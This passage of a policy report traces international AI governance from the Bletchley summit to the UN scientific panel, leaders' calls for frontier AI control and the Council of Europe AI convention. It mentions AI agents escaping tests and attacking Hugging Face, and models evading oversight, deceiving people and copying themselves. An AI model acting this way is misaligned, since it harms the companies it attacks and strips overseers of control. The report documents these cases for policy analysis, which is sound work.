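Even then the wording could change. In a draft of 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* published in full, governments only "take notes" of efforts on AI governance in international bodies. In the version that the EU approved, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), they instead "worked towards a mapping" of the field. In the published statement they take notes again, a small change that removed their claim to have done some work together.

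Governments adopt the text by agreement, which weakens the wording because nobody can outvote an objector. A host that wants many signatures has to soften any phrase that an important government won't accept. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies (2025, *Devoid of any meaning*) that looking for the "smallest common denominator" often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". Six days before the Paris summit, Hersey (2025, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*) reported that the drafts were becoming less ambitious on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance.

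The text of the New Delhi declaration was practically final nine days before the summit. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) differs from the published version only in small corrections and has the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries. India released the declaration a day late to get as many signatories as possible, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The extra day seems to have been used to find signatories, not to improve the text.

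A host can avoid the problem by publishing a summary in its own name, as Britain did with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), or by working with fewer countries. Ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley met separately with the EU and leading AI companies to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

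### Severe risk, company duties and follow-up

The quotations in the table come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), and the final texts of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris and the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi.

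| Summit | Severe risk | Company duties | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A research network, and "meeting again in 2024" |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that "evade human oversight" | "the particular responsibility of developers" | Thresholds for severe risk, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before Paris |
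| Paris, 2025 | None; the only risks named are those to "information integrity" | Governments "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits | "next AI milestones", a list of other events |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None; governments should better understand "potential security aspects" | Governments recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" | "continued cooperation" |

The Seoul ministers went furthest. They described how a model might evade oversight, including by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, and copying itself without human permission. They also accepted a role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models. Their statement had almost as many signatories as the Bletchley one, so a large group can agree on something specific if its members want to discuss the subject. China endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign the Seoul statement,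 which may have made agreement easier.

The Seoul commitment on risk thresholds shows how little a declaration can bind a state, even when it is specific. The UK government announced in a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that 27 nations had committed to work on thresholds. In the declaration, they only "plan to collaborate" on identifying the level at which a risk becomes severe, and having proposals ready for Paris is an "ambition". The Paris statement has no thresholds and no plan for developing them, as Transformer pointed out before the summit. No government broke a commitment, because none had promised a result. The existing thresholds come from companies, under separate commitments they made in Seoul.

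The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley text. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its signatories "take note" of seven initiatives and documents, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval.

In the Bletchley Declaration, states only "encourage" companies to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities, and they recommend a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They agree that the danger is real and that they should study it, which is much less than the pause letter had requested in spring 2023. None of the four declarations limits what anyone may build.

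### From safety to access and growth

According to TIME, governments first designed the AI summits to coordinate action on threats from advanced AI. The agenda began to widen in Seoul, where leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Safety was still the most developed of the three themes that year.

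The main break with the earlier summits came in Paris, where France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave it five topics: public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The earlier summits had a narrow focus and a limited guest list, but France wanted an equivalent of the UN's climate conferences, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The day before the summit opened, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

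India continued in this direction with an AI Impact Summit whose seven themes were mostly about spreading the use of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls it "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The hosts, France and India, had economic reasons for the change, since both wanted to attract investors and a meeting about catastrophe is a poor way to do that. The new American government had also dropped its predecessor's safety policy weeks before the Paris summit. Many other governments seem to have preferred the new subject too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations for a UN meeting in July 2026, governments were the only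 group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Why the United States and Britain declined in Paris

Explaining why Britain refused to sign the Paris text, a government spokesperson "agreed with much" of it but said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) gave almost the same explanation and added that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

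Britain's complaint about security has some basis, because the Paris declaration left out the passages on weapons and loss of control that Britain had helped write in Seoul. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even though that text is vaguer than the Paris one on both governance and security and Britain should have refused it by the standard it applied in Paris.

Another possible reason is that Britain didn't want to sign without the United States. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the Americans declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". There is no public evidence that ministers reasoned this way, though Downing Street's comment that it signs only what is in the national interest fits either explanation.

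The United States never gave a specific reason for not signing. American officials had reportedly raised concerns about the references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit*. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against too much regulation. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, which would not have appealed to a government opposed to global governance of AI.

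The New Delhi declaration contains much less to object to. It does not use the words "sustainable" or "inclusive", or mention the United Nations. The signatories promised to respect national sovereignty and supported policies that "enable innovation". MeriTalk noted that the emphasis on voluntary measures by industry matches the Trump administration's position.

The United States could therefore sign without changing any of its positions. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. The delegation spent much of the summit promoting exports of American AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It also signed a separate declaration with India that was "unapologetically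 friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today.

### What outlasted the meetings

The most durable results of the summits are a scientific report and a network of testing institutes, neither of which depends on every government agreeing to the same text.

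Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley. They received an interim edition in Seoul and the finished one just before Paris, and Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in 2026. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration refers to it. Its writers are independent, so a government can't get a paragraph it dislikes removed in exchange for signing. This is probably why the report still covers loss of control after the declarations dropped the subject.

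It is harder to tell how much the report has influenced governments. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July 2026 whose participants saw growing agreement across international forums on what the risks are, and credited it partly to the safety report and partly to a newer UN report. The remarks were anonymous and came from people who work on AI governance, so they are modest evidence of what ministers think. The European Policy Centre noted that the Paris statement had no substantial safety commitments, even though the first full edition of the safety report had just come out.

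The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with an annex to the Seoul declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), in which ten countries and the EU supported cooperation on the science of AI safety. Six months later, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya was the only member that had not supported the Seoul statement.

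The network still meets, but its members now concentrate on the science of testing AI systems (the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Dropping the word "safety" may have helped the network survive a change of government in Washington, and better methods of measurement are still useful for safety.

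Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms as signatories. According to the consultancy The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI by the next summit, and improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultures. The testing could improve safety if it reveals safeguards that work worse in some languages. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these contain no risk thresholds and no point at which a company must stop.

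The deadline for the usage data is clear enough to check. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, but as of the summer Meta had not filed a substantive report there.

### The G20's compact on work

Leaders also discuss AI in forums that were not set up to address safety. On 2 September 2026 the United States, then president of the G20 group of major economies, published the Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). Signatories pledge to "put workers at the heart" of the changes AI brings and, "on a voluntary basis", to invest in training and reskilling. The published text has a blank space before the word "pledges", apparently for the signatory's name, so it looks more like a form for individual pledges than a joint declaration.

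The compact is about employment, so it is reasonable that it leaves out biological weapons. But it also doesn't mention loss of control, even though it came six weeks after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its only reference to risk is a recommendation that governments take "risk-based approaches" to using AI in different sectors.

### Losing the subject or gaining states

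Several people who had warned governments about AI thought the summits no longer served their purpose. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told Transformer that its statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, told Davies that the weak wording had led countries not to sign.

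Tegmark's explanation has not held up well, because New Delhi's wording was weaker still and both governments that had refused in Paris endorsed it. His broader complaint is stronger, because the governments' wording on the danger became vaguer as the evidence for it grew.

One argument for a broader agenda is that it brought in more states. Bletchley had 28 countries and the EU, Paris had about 60 signatories, and New Delhi had 91 countries and international organisations within days of the summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Most of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have more reason to attend a meeting about affordable computing and training than one about thresholds for other countries' companies. A country that joins to gain access to computing and training may also be easier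 to involve in a safety agreement later.

This is a good reason to hold such meetings, but it does little to justify leaving severe risk out of the text. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, had both endorsed the Bletchley wording on catastrophic harm, so the extra signatures add little on that subject. It is also unclear how much influence the newcomers gained. More than one participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the UN's July 2026 meeting, not the New Delhi summit, as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance.

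Keeping the summits' agenda narrow might not have achieved much either. The Seoul summit had a narrower agenda and a specific promise on thresholds, but governments let that promise lapse within nine months.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI, which puts safety back on the agenda. Albert Rosti, a Swiss minister, wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo. The gaps between summits have grown each time, from under seven months after Bletchley to 16 months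 after New Delhi.

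## The United Nations and proposals for a new institution

All 193 member states of the United Nations have a seat in its General Assembly, whereas a summit host chooses its guests. Countries without AI companies therefore have more say in the Assembly than at most summits. But the Assembly cannot force anyone to act, and a concern has to pass through several stages before it can become a legal obligation.

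### How a concern moves through the UN

The Assembly usually starts with a resolution. Each member has one vote and none has a veto, but delegations prefer to adopt texts without voting, which helps a government with strong objections get wording removed. This resolution doesn't oblige any state to act. The Assembly can then appoint experts to assess the evidence and can set up a dialogue for governments to discuss it. Work on binding rules begins only with a negotiating mandate, a decision that tells states to draft a treaty.

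| Stage | Who decides | Who can stop it | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The Assembly | Enough members voting against; one state can force a vote but not win it alone | Adopted in August 2025 |
| Expert panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the Assembly appoints them | The Assembly | At work, with terms until February 2029 |
| Dialogue | The Assembly | The Assembly, by not renewing it | One session held, one planned for May 2027 |
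| Negotiating mandate | The Assembly | Formally the Assembly; in practice also the leading AI states, by staying away | None |
| Treaty | Each state for itself | Any state, but only for itself | No UN treaty |

Without the support of the leading AI states, a mandate could be almost pointless. According to figures from UN experts, cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. A treaty without those two countries would not cover most of the companies it was meant to restrain. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China are permanent members and can veto its decisions.

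### The scientific panel

According to a United Nations timeline, Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly about AI in 2017, and his advisory body called for global governance of it in 2023. In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Diplomats spent the next year working out the details. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised consultations held in January and February. By 17 July, diplomats had reached a fourth revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), which limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

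The Assembly adopted the final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have requested a vote, and it was evidently willing to oppose a resolution alone. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

The United States objected on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. It requested a recorded vote and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).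 A powerful state can't easily stop the Assembly from creating a body, but it can ignore the body's findings.

Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest, and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. They elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel reviews existing research and doesn't test models itself. Its mandate is to produce an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects.

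The panel published its preliminary report shortly before the dialogue's first session. It warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", a danger that the New Delhi declaration had left out months earlier. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms, and restated the evidence dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio led that report too, so the two reports are not fully independent.

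Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This is a reasonable way to protect a panel that the United States already distrusts, but it leaves governments free to welcome the findings without acting on them.

Tanner and colleagues write that the briefs planned in July were on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The first brief, which appeared on 21 September, was about losing human control of AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel had probably changed its priorities after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since Guterres cited that attack when he presented the brief's warnings. Bengio explained that control can fail when a system's goals differ from what people intend, it is able to pursue those goals, and its environment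 gives it the opportunity. The panel doubted that containment would be enough as systems become more autonomous and better at hiding their activity (WAM). It looked at incident reporting, independent audits and layered protection in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warned that these might also be inadequate.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum in which all UN member states met with companies, researchers and civil society. The co-chairs had consulted for six months beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. The sessions covered the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

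Guterres opened the meeting by asking for a global governance system. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, for the European Commission, warned against a race to the bottom.

The Geneva meeting produced discussion rather than a commitment, as intended under its mandate. Its co-chairs said afterwards that success would depend more on practical implementation than on new declarations. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting of specialists, some of whom found the Geneva discussion abstract.

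The Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. The panel's next annual report will inform that session. If the Assembly doesn't extend the dialogue, the panel will then work for almost two more years without the forum it was meant to inform.

### The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026.

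The text lists dangers including engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. The organisers left the exact prohibitions to negotiators, but suggested some on the campaign's website. These would bar governments from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They would also ban systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

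These examples would take very different amounts of work to implement. A state needs no model tests to promise that it will not hand nuclear decisions to AI, but a ban on systems able to copy themselves needs a test that all parties trust and access to every serious developer's models. The organisers want the lines to be "clear and verifiable" and would build them on companies' existing commitments, so that all advanced developers are held to the same thresholds. This would fix the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own thresholds.

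No government process had adopted the call by early December 2026, and with less than four weeks left, its target is almost certainly out of reach. The target was always very ambitious, since the UN needed 17 months just to go from agreeing on a scientific panel to appointing its members, and that panel has no power over anyone. American support was also missing from the start. Axios reported that no US officials spoke at a separate event on red lines during the 2025 Assembly, and that the event's co-founder, Nicolas Miailhe, wished Washington were more publicly supportive.

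The heads of the leading companies were cautious too. A Google DeepMind researcher and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed the call for red lines, but Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Altman and Amodei had both signed the milder extinction statement.

Amodei has since come closer to the idea. On 23 September 2026 he, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at a meeting France initiated. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons (ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026)). He also wanted common tests for loss of control, a reporting system for serious incidents, and ways for states to check that others were keeping their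 commitments. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would in effect be a red line, and probably the easiest to agree on, because most states have already renounced such weapons by treaty.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

Two days before that meeting, governments issued a non-binding call of their own, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched at UN headquarters. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page text on the Finnish president's website, contains three requests.

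| Addressee | Request | What the leaders leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access | Who makes the tests mandatory, and who chooses the evaluators |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Which incidents count, and who pays |
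| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" | The institution's powers, budget and starting date |

The proposed institution would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders also want AI to remain under human control, and do not want stronger oversight to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

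The leaders justify these requests by first citing recent cases of AI systems getting around their tests and into real systems. They then write that "leading scientists and executives" are warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". They don't name a specific warning, but they published the text nine days after Amodei's essay and welcome "recently launched initiatives" to manage the risks. This is good evidence that warnings from researchers and industry helped to justify the call, but weaker evidence that they prompted it, because the incidents come first in the text and may have been enough to prompt it.

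The requests also overlap only partly with Amodei's. The leaders' request for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks resembles his first step, but they don't mention the pace of development. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The White House made much the same choice in its accord eight days later.

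### Who signed

Early reports disagreed on the number of signatories. InfoCom reported 22 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission, while The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported 20 countries and the EU.

The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and the others represent 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Both Stubb and his prime minister signed for Finland, which probably explains the higher counts. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, but Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the Emirates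 are also on the list.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not among the signatories of the statement, as The Jakarta Post pointed out. France had not signed three days after the launch, according to ChannelNews. Other leaders can still sign.

### Thresholds, verification and money

The call creates no agency or testing regime, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. Governments have already let a similar promise made in Seoul lapse. Capability thresholds are also hard to define, as Anthropic found with its own, and 193 governments would have to agree on these.

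Stubb personally prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN. He left the form open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it was under the UN, and he hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. The comparison with nuclear inspections mainly shows what AI inspectors would lack. Nuclear inspectors can measure and seal uranium, but a company can copy a model's weights in a few hours, and a test result depends on how hard the testers tried. An AI inspectorate would probably have to monitor the chips used for training, or place evaluators inside companies as Amodei proposes. The leaders don't choose between these options.

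They don't mention money either, although two of the three requests would be expensive. Britain's testing institute, which serves one country, costs about $80 million a year. An institution that gave every region trusted evaluation would cost far more unless it relied on existing national institutes.

The leaders address the first request to companies, but a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Governments can, and one of the signatories heads the European Commission, which already enforces binding rules on frontier models in the EU. Most of the other signatories lead countries with few or no frontier developers, so their laws would influence these companies mainly through the threat of losing customers there.

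### Reactions

Guterres welcomed the call the day it launched and again asked member states to explore a new institution. Five days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). His support makes it easier to get the idea onto the UN's agenda, but he can't create an intergovernmental institution on his own authority.

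The US government was hostile. On the Saturday before the launch, President Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Three days later he told the Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The American position had hardly changed since Michael Kratsios addressed the Security Council a year earlier. Støre may have had this in mind when he suggested that the smaller, more focused G7 and G20 could also take up the subject.

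Campaigners thought the leaders had asked for too little. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's speeches and declarations but wanted every country to adopt four "practical solutions": licences that require companies to show their systems are safe before developing and releasing them, liability for companies and executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and exclusion from the market for companies that don't comply. In *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Brakel (2026) called the leaders' proposed institution and on-site inspectors "excellent first steps, but we need more". He wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, until researchers know how to make it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China,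 and warned them not to shield companies from liability in exchange for inspections.

Most of what Aguirre wants is national law, so the signatories could act on it without waiting for the UN. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, likewise said that a global agreement would take years, but that the EU and the United States could already hold the companies to account by enforcing the EU's existing laws and laws against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He thought prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

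The criticism is fair for the Commission, which has yet to fine anyone over the escaped AI agents. It is less fair for Moldova or Kenya, which can do little about an American company's training runs except ask for an international body. The call might also have had fewer signatories if it had asked for licences or a halt.

### Paris, Bridgetown and the Security Council

The most substantial follow-up came from France. On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, partly by video, and they produced the Paris Call for AI Safety. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names the governments that signed as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The other five had already signed in September, so France was the only new signatory. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part, but their governments are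 not among the six. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also attended, so the administration was at least willing to listen.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, which was new. Developers promised to report their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository, and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm across borders. The French presidency presented the text as the first to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That description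 gives too little credit to the Seoul commitments of 2024.

The Paris Call addresses some questions the September leaders left open. It bases evaluation on the existing network of national testing institutes, and the repository would let outsiders compare results. But the French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, which helped organise the red lines call, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

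Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres urged UN member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He was speaking at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

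The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He recommended using the panel and the dialogue to reach this agreement. But the first danger he described was AI on the battlefield, which neither body may discuss.

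The Assembly had not opened negotiations on such a framework by early December. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The dialogue's May 2027 session will fall about halfway through the year Guterres asked for.

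## Binding treaties on AI and the talks on autonomous weapons

The framework Guterres has asked for will bind a government only if it is written as a treaty and that government consents to it. Governments have finished one treaty on AI, which is not yet in force, and since 2014 they have been discussing another on autonomous weapons. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a useful comparison because thousands of scientists petitioned for a ban and got part of what they wanted.

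### How a treaty becomes binding

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. A government that signs supports the text but does not yet have to carry it out. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must only refrain from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and many governments need their parliament's approval first. An American president normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

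The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Some treaties let a state make a reservation, a statement that a particular clause will not apply to it. The table shows how these steps work in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The rules come from the convention's text (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Step | What it means | Rule in the AI convention |
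|---|---|---|
| Signature | Support for the text | Open to the Council's members, the EU, and other states that helped to write it |
| Ratification | Consent to be bound | Each signatory decides for itself, with no deadline |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind those that have ratified | Three to four months after the fifth ratification, if at least three are from the Council's members |
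| Reservation | A clause does not apply to that state | Only one kind, for federal states |
| Withdrawal | The state leaves | At any time, with effect three to four months later |
| Enforcement | Consequences of a breach | Reports to a conference of the parties, and negotiation over disputes |

A state that breaks a treaty acts illegally, but it may face nothing worse than complaints. There is no world police force, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. To enforce treaties, governments mostly rely on reports, inspections, their own courts and the fear that others will stop complying too.

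### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Countries that ratify the convention must have laws or other measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must identify and reduce the risks, require testing before first use "where appropriate", and give affected people a way to complain to an authority. Each must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI. A government could meet this duty by considering a ban and deciding against it. The clause resembles the pause letter but concerns uses of AI, whereas the letter was about training more powerful models.

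The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a government only has to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this a "get-out clause" for the private sector, which is a little harsh because a government that chooses other measures still has to report on them. But the companies that train frontier models are in the category where governments have the most freedom.

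The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for security and for most private companies to limit the convention's effect.

A third exemption covers research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't cover a test whose agents escape, but would have to show that breaking into a company's computers threatens human rights. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for research, and the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during the kind of research that both exempt.

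By early December 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and two ratifications. The EU ratified on 15 May and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), which lists no further ratification for November. The convention still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe members, because Bosnia is a member and the EU is not. Even if all three arrived before the end of December, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

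The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine, but not China. The 27 EU countries are not listed separately because the EU joined on their behalf. This slows the count of ratifications, because the EU's counts only once and does not help to reach the minimum of three Council members. Of the Council's 19 members outside the EU, 15 have signed and one has ratified.

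Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, so governments get credit for supporting it without having to change their laws. Ratifying it can require a parliamentary vote and a legal review. It would also bring the conference of the parties closer to starting work, which could develop shared expectations about what the vague clauses require.

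The AI convention's delay in entering into force is not yet unusual. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and took 31 months to enter into force. The AI convention would match that if the last three ratifications it needs came this month. The lack of US ratification matters more. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, has not ratified it.

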